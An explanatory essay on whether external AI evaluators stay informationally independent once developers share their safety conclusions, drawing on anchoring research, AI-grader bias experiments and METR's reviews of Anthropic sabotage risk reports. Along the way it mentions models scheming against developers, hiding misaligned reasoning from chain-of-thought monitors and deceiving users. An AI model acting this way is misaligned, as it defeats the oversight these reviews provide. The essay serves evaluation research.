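# Do outside AI evaluators stay independent after seeing the developer's own safety conclusions?

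## What outside evaluators do and what developers show them first

An *external evaluator* is a person or organization that tests an AI model, or reviews the case for its safety, without working for the *developer*, the company that built it. External evaluators include nonprofits, government institutes, consultancies and individual specialists, such as virologists. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has given outside groups early versions of its models since GPT-4 in 2023, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, has similar arrangements. By the time the evaluators begin, the developer has usually run its own tests and formed a view of how dangerous the model is, and it usually shares part of that view with them. The question is how independent the evaluators' conclusions are after that.

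In August 2026 Anthropic issued a *risk report*, a developer's written argument, with evidence, that a model's risk stands at a stated level. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the part about AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and a large amount of unpublished data, so METR's staff knew Anthropic's conclusion while they formed their own. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but adds that those models may plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The disagreement suggests that METR did not simply accept Anthropic's conclusion. The agreement is harder to interpret, because nobody, including METR, can say what the same staff would have concluded from the same data without seeing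 Anthropic's answer. Teams that test a new model are often in this position too, because they receive the model with some account of what the developer has found.

The worry is what psychologists call *anchoring*, when a number or conclusion seen earlier influences a later judgement more than its value as evidence justifies. A developer's finding is evidence, often good evidence, so an evaluator who moves towards it for that reason is reasoning well.

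A developer can also shape an outside verdict without stating any conclusion, by choosing which dangers to consider and how each might come about (its *threat framing*). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors to work to. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, picks its own areas. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) lists freedom to choose the risks as one source of outside testing's legitimacy.

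A *system card* is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safety conclusions. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, for example, gives the share of the model's messages that broke no safety policy in test conversations about mental health, and compares it with earlier models. *Elicitation* is the work of drawing out the strongest performance a model can give in a test. If an evaluator does this badly, a dangerous model can get a reassuring score. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), performance in a hacking test improved by up to 59% when the AI Security Institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), and was still improving at the top of that range.

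### Kinds of outside assessment

OpenAI, in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), divides its external testing into three forms. In one, *independent evaluation*, an outside team uses its own methods to make its own claim about a capability. For GPT-5, such teams covered long autonomous tasks, laboratory planning, offensive hacking and scheming (a model covertly working against its developer).

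In a *methodology review*, outside evaluators examine tests that the developer ran. While preparing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI ran its own experiment to test how dangerous a malicious user could make the model through further training. It then spent several weeks showing assessors the outputs and training procedure and collecting their recommendations. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had not adopted the others. It chose a review because few groups outside the large developers have the infrastructure to repeat an experiment of that size.

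In *expert probing*, specialists test the model directly. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, a panel tried its own biology scenarios on a version of each model that never refuses requests. The panel members scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice.

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts outside assessments into three types by purpose. In *confirmation*, the assessor checks whether the developer ran its tests properly and whether its conclusions follow. The assessor may rerun tests with identical prompts and scoring, review their design, or trace the whole argument from results to safety claim. In *robustness* work, the assessor examines safety claims using methods it selects, including deliberate attempts to break the safeguards. In *supplementation*, the assessor provides expertise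 or staff for the developer's internal assessments, which has little to do with checking claims.

Confirmation and methodology review start from the developer's claim by design, since a reviewer can't check whether evidence supports a conclusion without reading the conclusion. For example, a reviewer might start with the claim that a model cannot meaningfully help anyone make a biological weapon, then examine the tests and assumptions behind it. The reviewer would look for circular arguments and check whether the developer has treated a failure to find danger as proof of safety. The Frontier Model Forum considers it useful to work within the developer's framework because this lets a reviewer see where a method overestimates or underestimates risk.

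None of the six kinds rules out a briefing. In expert probing, the specialists invented their scenarios, but OpenAI describes the exercise as a stress test of its own claims about how much the model would help a novice. Independent evaluation and robustness work leave the method to the outsider. But the Forum defines robustness work as an assessment of safety claims, and it suggests that assessors may benefit from documentation of known capabilities and, for attacks on safeguards, from a list of known vulnerabilities so that they do not waste effort.

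In the autumn of 2026 developers began to place evaluators inside their companies, an arrangement called *embedded assessment*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, the interpretability company Goodfire, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Apollo Research, which studies scheming. Apollo had already proposed, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), that the evaluator's task is to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims, and its work at OpenAI follows that plan. OpenAI's announcement, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), lists four claims for Apollo to assess, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer and that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) phrases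 the same four topics as open questions, such as whether training creates the incentive and whether subversion occurs. The two wordings allow the same tests but differ in what a team would assume by default if the evidence were thin. Nobody has measured whether that difference matters in practice in this setting.

METR's part of the programme gives the evaluator more discretion. OpenAI selects the training run, its largest reinforcement learning run so far, but METR sets its own priorities within it.

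### The order of an engagement

Engagements differ, but most pass through the same steps: contract, access, briefing, testing, draft, the developer's review, publication.

OpenAI's assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the excerpts OpenAI has published define confidential information broadly enough to include the assessor's own work product. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who will work on site, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

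By default, OpenAI gives outside evaluators a version of the model meant for the public. For tests that need more, it has supplied early checkpoints, versions with fewer safeguards, and the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before answering. Apollo Research complains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outsiders often got only the final version, shortly before release. Embedded evaluators get more access, but how much varies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. Transluce says its six-week pilot at OpenAI is not comparable to that. It can request more access during the pilot, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what it got. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry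 it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many researchers complain the programme falls far short of what the company promised.

The developer then briefs the evaluators, either with a single packet or in a conversation that continues through the testing. The briefing may include any of the following.

- Results of its own tests. OpenAI says it gave GPT-5's evaluators "select evaluation results" to make the capability gains concrete. METR (2025), writing about GPT-4.5, found such information helpful for putting its own observations in context, and the AI Security Institute wants internal results so that it can calibrate.
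- Advice on elicitation. OpenAI shares specific guidance on drawing out its models' best performance, and asks evaluators of capability to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding agent.
- Test material. When the AI Security Institute tried to break the safeguards of GPT-5.5, it measured success on malicious queries that OpenAI had provided.
- Answers to a questionnaire. For GPT-5, OpenAI filled in an "assurance checklist", and in METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) the evaluators credit those answers with raising their confidence that their own measurements were not misleading.
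- Internal documents and interviews. Anthropic gave METR existing internal materials, written replies and conversations with key employees for a review in 2025. For a later one it supplied a draft of its own internal review and replies to more than two dozen questions, as recorded in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

These items carry very different amounts of verdict. Advice on how to keep a model on track through a long task tells an evaluator how to test and almost nothing about what the developer concluded. A draft internal review may hold a judgement of the whole argument, with reasons attached. Test results lie somewhere between. A score is not a verdict, but "select" results are results that somebody selected, and an evaluator who does not know the rule of selection cannot correct for it. The checklist is a different sort of thing again: it is testimony,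 and METR used it to decide how far to trust its own data. (It had good reason to ask. Some of the facts that bear on whether a test is sound are ones only the developer knows.)

The AI Security Institute described three tiers of testing in 2024: automated tests that it can finish within a few days, fuller tests with manual elicitation that take one to two weeks, and work with expert attackers or human trials that may run for several weeks. To save time, it writes and approves its experiments and draft reports before it receives the model.

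The evaluator then drafts its findings and the developer reads them. For GPT-5, METR sent OpenAI an interim report on 1 August 2025 and published on 7 August. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what had been removed in between: details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about the interim report. Sato said none of the removals affected the conclusions or the tone. METR followed a similar order in its exercise with several developers in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how the evaluators prepared a private report for each company, obtained its approval for the non-public facts they could disclose, and only then wrote the public report. A summary of the results may also appear in the system card, so the evaluator's draft can in turn influence the developer's published account.

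### Three senses of independence

People who call an evaluator independent may mean different things. One is *financial independence*. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, but no payment depends on the results. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, and METR accepts none for its evaluations beyond free access and tokens, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. Another is *editorial independence*, or control of the text. Terms range from requiring the developer's written approval before publication, as in OpenAI's contract excerpts, to allowing the developer only to redact. Even so, redaction removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

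Independence here means *informational independence*, in which one judge's errors do not depend on another's. Independent judges may still agree very often if both are usually right, but they must not make errors together for a common reason.

Anchoring on a conclusion is one such reason, but there are more ordinary ones. Suppose a developer underrates its model because the testing software drops older notes during a long task. If the evaluator uses the same software, both scores will be too low, and their agreement will be weak evidence even though the evaluator never saw the developer's score. Similarly, if the developer leaves a danger off its list and the evaluator works from that list, both will miss it. "Methodological independence", the Frontier Model Forum's term for the freedom to choose one's own tests, guards against the shared software problem but doesn't stop an evaluator from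 reading the developer's answer first.

The published rules cover money and redaction in much more detail than when evaluators see the developer's conclusions. Anthropic defines independence as holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. On the same page, it says it aims to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. There are serious arguments for this aim, but pursuing it leads evaluators to rely more on the developer's information and, unless someone separates the two, on its interpretation. The three principles that OpenAI set out in 2025 cover confidentiality, access and pay, but none specifies when an assessor learns the company's own results. An unpaid nonprofit with full control of its text can therefore still depend heavily on the developer's view. A contractor paid by the developer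 would have little financial independence, but would be largely independent of the developer's view if it chose its own tests and finished them before reading the briefing.

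## How an earlier conclusion changes a later judgement

If an evaluator reads the developer's safety conclusion before testing, it might pull their own estimate towards it, make them think of fewer dangers, or influence which tests they choose. The conclusion might also be good evidence, in which case the evaluator should adjust their estimate. Psychologists have studied these effects for decades, mostly with students and unimportant questions, and computer scientists have recently run similar experiments on language models.

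### A number pulls an estimate

The best-known demonstration is in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to pick a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. The gap between the estimates was a bit more than a third of the gap between the starting numbers, although participants had watched the wheel spin and had no reason to treat the result as informative. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

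Tversky and Kahneman attribute the effect to *insufficient adjustment*, in which people start from the number in front of them, move towards something more plausible, and stop too soon. In another of their experiments, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had presumably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated, so an anchor can come from a person's own unfinished work as well as from somebody else.

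The other main explanation is *selective recall*. To decide whether the true percentage is above or below 65, a person has to consider whether it could be 65, which brings to mind facts that fit a high number, such as how many African countries there are. Those facts are still in mind when the person makes the estimate, so it may rest on one-sided evidence even if the person adjusts enough. Both explanations could be true, but they suggest different remedies. More effort should help someone who stops adjusting too soon, but it may do little for someone who recalls mostly one-sided evidence. That person would do better to look for reasons why the number is wrong.

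In an AI evaluation, a developer might tell an outside team that its model solved 20% of a set of hacking tasks, and the team's first run might give 35%. With insufficient adjustment, the team starts from the developer's 20% and moves up only to 27%. With selective recall, the team checks the surprising successes for tasks the model solved through a loophole, but doesn't review the failures because it expected them. It may have a good reason for every success it disqualifies, but it hasn't checked whether broken software caused some of the failures.

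Correct figures can also mislead a reviewer. A complex system fails if any one of its essential parts fails, and Tversky and Kahneman argue that people underestimate the chance of this because they start from the small probability that a single part fails. Suppose a risk report correctly gives each of ten independent routes to a catastrophe a 1% chance. The chance that at least one of them happens is about 9.6%, but a reviewer who starts from 1% and adjusts upwards by intuition will probably give a lower estimate.

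*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have reproduced anchoring in courtroom sentencing, negotiation, financial markets and property valuation. It also reports that the effect persists even when people know about it, have expertise or have incentives to be accurate. The paper relies partly on a literature review, and such reviews can overstate an effect because journals prefer positive results. Still, the range of settings makes it unlikely that the basic effect is a fluke. It doesn't show how large the effect would be in a professional review, where the judge has weeks of data.

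### A list of threats limits the search

The way a developer frames a threat can influence an evaluator even if the developer gives no number or verdict. In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment they had published two years earlier. It used a *fault tree*, a chart that breaks a failure down into its possible causes, to show why a car might not start. The full chart had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh category, "all other problems". Two groups of students saw versions with three branches removed. All participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged in each category.

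If the students had noticed what was missing, they would have moved its whole share into "all other problems", but they moved very little of it. The experimenters then repeated the test with professional car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Who saw the chart | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | none | 7.8% | |
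| 29 students | starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | none | 6.0% | |
| 16 mechanics | starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Most of the missing share went to the branches that remained. The battery's share of failures, for example, rose from 26% to 43% in the first group of students with a shortened chart. In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened chart also judged it less likely that a car would fail to start. This result is more worrying for a risk review because it suggests that leaving a danger off the list can lower the estimate of the total risk.

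Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students to what the chart left out, but their figures suggest the mechanics did slightly better than that. The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "all other problems", compared with 16% for the students who saw the same shortened chart, though the groups of mechanics were small. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust completely.

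Some of this may be due to trust rather than forgetfulness. A reasonable person might assume that whoever drew the chart included the main causes, and so give "all other problems" a small share. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) lists this kind of credibility as one of three possible explanations, along with the missing causes not coming to mind and the categories being ambiguous.

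An outside biology team can be in the same position as the mechanics. A developer's threat framing might cover help with planning an attack, obtaining materials and growing a pathogen, but omit help with working out why an experiment failed. The developer might also add a final item, "other risks", and invite comments. The experiment suggests that this invitation would help little, because the students had the same kind of category and were told that the chart was probably incomplete. A team of virologists would probably think of more missing items than students looking at a car chart, but it would have to search for them deliberately.

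### A hypothesis steers the choice of tests

Evaluators also choose what to test, and a claim about where a model is dangerous suggests some tests more than others. In a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960, the experimenter has a rule in mind, "increasing numbers", and tells the participant only that 2, 4, 6 fits it. The participant tries to work out the rule by proposing other triples and hearing whether each one fits. Many people guess something like "numbers increasing by 2" and try triples that match the guess, such as 6, 8, 10. These also fit the real rule, so the participants hear yes every time and become confident in a wrong guess.

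In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (1987), Klayman and Ha describe a *positive test strategy*, in which people test cases where they expect to find the property they are interested in. Klayman and Ha show that whether the strategy works depends on how the person's guess relates to the truth.

In Wason's task, the guess that the numbers increase by 2 is too narrow. Every triple that increases by 2 is also an increasing triple, so no positive test can prove the guess wrong, and the participant has to try a triple that doesn't fit it, such as 2, 4, 7. If the true rule were "consecutive even numbers", the guess would be too broad, and only positive tests could prove it wrong (1, 3, 5 increases by 2, but the experimenter would say no). If the rule were "three even numbers", the guess would partly overlap with it, and either kind of test could prove the guess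 wrong.

Suppose a developer has concluded that its model deceives users only when instructed to reach a goal at any cost. An evaluator reads this conclusion, writes 50 scenarios with such instructions, finds deception in most of them, and reports that the developer was right. If the model also deceives users when a task is merely frustrating, none of the 50 scenarios would reveal it. To check for this, the evaluator needed scenarios in which the developer expected the model to be honest.

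Klayman and Ha argue that positive testing is a good general strategy under realistic conditions. If a model misbehaves on one ordinary request in 10,000, for example, an evaluator who tries 200 ordinary requests at random has about a 2% chance of seeing it happen. Testing where someone already suspects trouble is far more efficient. In safety reviews, however, a reassuring conclusion is often a claim that the danger stays within certain limits. If that conclusion is wrong, the limits are probably too narrow, and positive tests cannot reveal the mistake.

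A change of labels greatly improved people's success at Wason's number-triple task. In one version, the experimenter called each triple either "DAX" or "MED" instead of saying whether it fit the rule. DAX meant increasing numbers and MED meant everything else. Participants ran even fewer negative tests than usual, but they treated DAX and MED as two hypotheses and ran positive tests of each. An evaluator could similarly treat "where the model is honest" as a separate claim with its own test scenarios, rather than as whatever remains after the dangerous cases.

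### When moving towards the developer is right

A developer has usually had the model for longer than an outside team, knows more about its training and has run more tests. If the team gets 30% on a set of programming tasks after two weeks, then learns that the developer got 50%, the most likely explanation is that the team's elicitation fell short, so it should raise its estimate of the model's ability.

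The team's move from 30% to 45% isn't enough to tell whether this was anchoring or good sense. An experiment can distinguish the two if the right amount of movement is known in advance. One way is to use a worthless number, so that any movement is a mistake. This only works if the judge can tell that the number is worthless, as with the wheel. Another is to use a source of stated reliability. Suppose a judge starts at even odds on whether a model is safe, and a source that is right 80% of the time, whether or not the model is safe, calls it safe. The judge should now be 80% confident, and a judge who says 95% is relying on the source too much. A third way is to make true and false claims about the same thing, all of which the judge can check, and see whether the judge accepts the false ones as readily as the true ones.

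Seeing other people's numbers can even improve estimates. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group to name extreme values for quantities such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking, chosen so that the true value would lie beyond them only 10% of the time. It lay beyond them 24% of the time, so the group was overconfident. A second group saw these values and judged the odds that the true value was above or below each one. In effect, this group gave an average probability of 34% to outcomes that occurred 26% of the time. It was too cautious, probably because it anchored on the stated values or on 50-50 odds, but its error was smaller than the first group's.

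The distinction between anchoring and deference matters less for informational independence than it may seem. If the developer's estimate of 50% is wrong, the outside team that moved from 30% to 45% now shares part of the error, even though it had a good reason to move. Deference can make the team's estimate more accurate on average while making its agreement with the developer less useful as a check.

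### Peer reviewers who revised their scores

Most of these experiments tested lay people on questions outside their work. In *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023), Liu, Jecmen and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 108 researchers who had or were working towards a PhD and had recently published in computer science or a related field. At computer science conferences, reviewers score a paper, read the authors' reply and may then revise their scores. They seldom do so, and at NeurIPS 2016 scores changed in only 9.8% of reviews. Reviewers may be anchoring on their own first scores.

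The trial asked each participant to review a fake paper whose main results were in an animated graph. The control group saw the full animation, which ended with the paper's method well ahead of the alternative (2.63 against 2.21, on a scale from 1 to 5). The other group saw a frozen frame in which the method had reached only 2.23. After these reviewers submitted their scores, the experimenters falsely blamed a technical error, showed them the full animation and let them revise. Both groups had then seen the same results, so the revised scores ought to match the control group's. Blaming a technical error also gave the reviewers no reason to punish the paper's authors for the mistake.

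The frozen graph lowered the initial scores. A randomly chosen control reviewer had a 64% chance of rating the paper's evaluation higher than a randomly chosen reviewer who had seen the frozen graph, where 50% would mean no difference. After the revisions, that figure was 49%, and the figure for the overall score was 50%, leaving no detectable difference between the groups.

This is good evidence against a strong form of anchoring, in which experts cannot let go of a first impression. But with 108 participants, the trial could have missed a small effect. It also made the correction unusually easy to accept, since the new graph was plainly better and nobody had to admit to a misjudgement. The anchor was the reviewer's own earlier score, whereas an evaluator who reads a system card sees someone else's conclusion. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment on the influence of other people's judgements,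 in which 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores from fictitious reviewers. Some of these changes may have been sensible, because the participants believed the other scores were real.

### AI graders

Testing a model can produce thousands of transcripts, more than a team can read, so evaluators often use an *AI grader*, a language model that scores or reviews another model's behaviour. Experimenters can give a grader the same material many times, with and without an earlier verdict, which would be very hard to do with human evaluators.

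Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether seeing an earlier score changes how a model grades a text. Eight models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, scored the same 20 texts of moderate to good quality from 0 to 5. In one condition they saw only the task, the text and the scoring guide. In another they also saw a note saying that the text was a revision and giving the previous attempt's score, which the experimenters had picked at random from below the pass mark of 4. Across about 185,000 valid scores, seven of the eight models scored the texts lower when they saw the note. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores dropped by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama-3.1-8B's hardly changed. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points with Claude and 14 with GPT-4.1.

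The graders did not know that the earlier score was random. A grader that took it for a real evaluation had some reason to follow it, so the experiment shows that the graders' scores depended on an earlier verdict, but not whether this was irrational. The pattern also differs from the one with the wheel. When GPT-4.1 graded one of the texts, the presence of the note changed its most likely score from 5 to 4, but changing the earlier score from 1.0 to 3.9 made almost no difference. GPT-4.1 may have been responding more to the news that an earlier attempt had failed than to the number.

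The same team tested GPT-4.1 on real messages that people had classified as complying with a company's rules or not. On messages that an earlier classifier had labelled wrongly, GPT-4.1 gave the correct label 22% of the time without the note and 11% of the time when the note included the wrong label. Among messages that GPT-4.1 classified correctly on its own, seeing a wrong label made it switch to that label 10% of the time.

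Software security offers a closer parallel to a safety review, because the grader must decide whether something is dangerous. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), Shahriar, Cai and colleagues gave eight models 435 pieces of C and C++ code with known flaws and 435 harmless counterparts. The prompt said that an automated analysis had marked the code either "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE", regardless of whether the code was flawed. The table gives the difference between the two labels, in percentage points.

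| Model | Extra flaws found after "VULNERABLE" | Extra false alarms after "VULNERABLE" |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 | +40.9 | +44.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +28.1 | +32.4 |
| Qwen3 Coder | +27.7 | +24.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +25.4 | +20.3 |
| LLaMA 4 | +9.2 | +9.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4.3 | +5.3 |
| GPT 5.2 | −9.3 | −10.9 |
| Mistral 3 | −9.4 | −13.5 |

The two figures in each row are close, which indicates that the label made a model more or less likely to raise an alarm but did not make it better at telling flawed code from sound code. GPT 5.2 and Mistral 3 instead raised more alarms about code marked safe, perhaps because they treated the label as suspect. Mistral 3 did follow the verdict, by 22 points, when it was given a milder message that the code had passed or failed its routine checks. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a grader will lean towards the developer's view, or correct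 for the lean by subtracting a fixed amount.

The wording of the task mattered too. Shahriar and colleagues asked the models either to verify that code followed secure coding guidelines or to identify potential violations of them. All eight found more of the real flaws when asked for violations, by about 20 percentage points on average, but false alarms also rose. The result is relevant to the two wordings of Apollo Research's assignment at OpenAI, as claims to assess and as open questions. People may be less sensitive to wording than language models are, but a team that puts the developer's wording into its grader's prompt can expect it to affect the results.

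*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) comes nearest to separating bad deference from good. The researchers also had models look for flaws in code, and gave them notes that appeared to come from an analysis program. Some notes were true, some falsely said that a missing safety check was present, and some falsely warned that an existing check was missing. The models could test every claim against the code, and Liu and Gao compared the false notes with true ones about the same operations. Across 11 model configurations and 16,572 audits, false assurances did more harm than false warnings. They lowered detection of real flaws by 11 percentage points for one model and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven others. False warnings never significantly reduced accuracy. The models seem to have responded to a false warning by looking for the check and finding it, while a false assurance gave them no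 reason to look. If graders treat safety documents the same way, reassuring statements need the most checking.

Liu and Gao's preliminary work found an effect similar to the one in the fault tree. They asked a model to judge 30 pairs of flawed and repaired functions, and it judged both functions correctly in 10 pairs. When they gave it a checklist made from the program's findings, it got only 5 or 6 pairs right, because it called more functions safe once it had dealt with the items on the list. The sample is tiny, but the mistake resembles that of a reviewer who works through a developer's list of threats and looks no further.

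Earlier verdicts on other cases can also influence a grader, which is a risk when it scores many transcripts in one conversation. *AMEL* (2026) tested how the general slant of earlier messages affects later judgements. According to a summary in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), the effect appeared across 12 models and was strongest on items the model was unsure about. The position of the slanted messages in the conversation made no difference. The models also leaned away from the slant when it conflicted with an item's correct answer, so they were not just copying it.

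Telling the grader to ignore the earlier verdict has had mixed results. When Kapetanovic and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to disregard previous scores, the drop on one summarisation task was 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without the instruction. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the drop to 0.63. A similar instruction worked much better on the company messages. A wrong label lowered accuracy by 8 percentage points without the instruction, and the estimated loss with it was zero. Liu and Gao tried several instructions. The most promising one presented the assurances as claims to verify, but it failed when they repeated the test on new code.

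Even an effective warning can introduce other errors. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) gave graders an incomplete record meant to help them spot outdated documents. The graders missed problems that they had caught from the texts alone. Warning them that the record was incomplete restored most or all of those catches for Gemini and GPT-5.5, but also brought back the false alarms that the record had prevented. These graders seem to have stopped using the record altogether, when ideally they would have trusted it on some items and not on others.

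Liu and Gao had more success with a change of procedure. They had the model check each note against the code in a separate step, then showed it which notes had failed the check before it gave its verdict. This raised one model's accuracy when the notes gave false assurances by 12 percentage points on 300 new pairs of functions, without reducing the benefit of true notes. For a second model the gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance. The procedure can only be used when the grader has something to check a claim against, such as code. A grader can't use a transcript to check a developer's statement about how training went, so the surest protection is to leave such statements out of the prompt.

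## Published reviews of AI developers' safety arguments

METR's published reviews of AI developers' safety arguments often record what the reviewers read, when they read it, what they objected to and what the developer then changed. They do not compare reviewers who saw the developer's conclusion with reviewers who did not, as an experiment could. When METR agrees with a developer, the developer may have been right from the start, it may have fixed its argument after METR criticised it, or the reviewers may have anchored on the conclusion they had read. More than one of these explanations may be true.

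METR grades its objections by how much they undermine the developer's main conclusion. A *minor* issue is very unlikely to change that conclusion. A *significant* issue creates real doubt about some part of the argument but doesn't overturn the conclusion. A *critical* issue is serious enough that METR disagrees with the conclusion. METR found no critical issues in the three Anthropic reports it reviewed between August 2025 and May 2026.

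### The pilot sabotage report

In its summer 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible *sabotage risk*, the danger that a model acting on its own contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. An appendix to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how the review went.

The official review began on 20 August, though a few METR staff had already commented informally on earlier drafts. Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft of the report and, shortly afterwards, a draft of a parallel review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team. METR's reviewers therefore had both Anthropic's argument and its internal criticism of that argument near the start of their work. METR does not mention whether its reviewers listed their own objections before opening the internal review. If they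 had, comparing the two lists would show how much METR found by itself.

An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR attributes much of the drop to Anthropic addressing many of its points in the final report. The totals understate the number of changes, because some of the remaining issues are new and METR raised others only in conversation. They also don't show why each old issue disappeared. Anthropic may have added evidence, or it may have persuaded METR that a point didn't matter, and a reviewer anchored to the developer's conclusions would be too easy to persuade.

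METR's questions also led Anthropic to find a mistake. Evaluators read a model's chain of thought for signs of bad intentions, but this works less well if training has pressured the model to leave those signs out. Early in the review, METR sent Anthropic an assurance checklist similar to the one it had used for GPT-5. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the models' reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

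This is good evidence against strong anchoring, because METR questioned a reassuring answer it could have accepted. The checklist may have helped, because it set out what METR needed to be able to assume about any model, so the questions depended little on what Anthropic had concluded about this one. But Anthropic did the investigating, and METR could hardly have found the problem alone. If Anthropic had been careless when it looked again, both organisations would have kept the same false belief.

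METR tried to guard against this by asking to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to the checklist. It completed only one interview before publication, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

METR once considered running Anthropic's monitors, the systems that watch for misbehaviour, on a dataset of model behaviours that METR had collected. After consulting Anthropic's researchers, it dropped the idea because it decided the test would reveal little, as the behaviours in the dataset did not closely match what the monitors were meant to detect. That reason is sensible, but a gap between what an outside group collects and what a developer monitors may also deserve attention.

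METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main remaining objection was that Opus 4 might do significant misaligned reasoning "instinctually", without writing it down, and that Anthropic's tests might miss this. METR still thought this unlikely, because of its experience with earlier models and because Opus 4's capabilities were limited. It had measured the models' performance on software tasks separately from the review, so its view of their capabilities did not depend on Anthropic's report. This supports the simplest explanation for METR's agreement, which is that Anthropic was right.

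### The Opus 4.6 report

In February 2026 Anthropic sent METR a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again received drafts of the report and of Anthropic's internal review, and could ask Anthropic questions. METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. METR then published two reviews, one of the 11 February version it had first received and one of the revision. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the review of the 11 February version.

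In the February version of its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible". METR reached the same conclusion in the same words in the March version, after removing two significant issues and six minor ones. It described its changes as "mostly subtractive". METR changed its ratings for only one of Anthropic's claims, that Anthropic's current training practices were relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals, from "mostly agree" to "agree".

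METR agreed with the overall conclusion before Anthropic revised the report, so the revisions can't explain that agreement. A developer revises the passages that a reviewer has criticised, so even a fully independent reviewer will usually finish with fewer objections. The direction of the changes is therefore not evidence of anchoring.

The list of removed issues lets readers ask whether METR gave way too easily. One of the two significant issues was that Anthropic had focused on reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, as the main source of dangerous goals, although other stages of training could plausibly produce them too. The other was a request for Anthropic to state more clearly which capabilities a model would need for sabotage, ideally in claims that a test could refute. METR dropped that request but still complained in its March summary that Anthropic made few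 falsifiable predictions about which long tasks Opus 4.6 could complete. METR reproduces its old objections but not the new wording that satisfied it, so readers would have to compare the two drafts of Anthropic's report to judge the changes.

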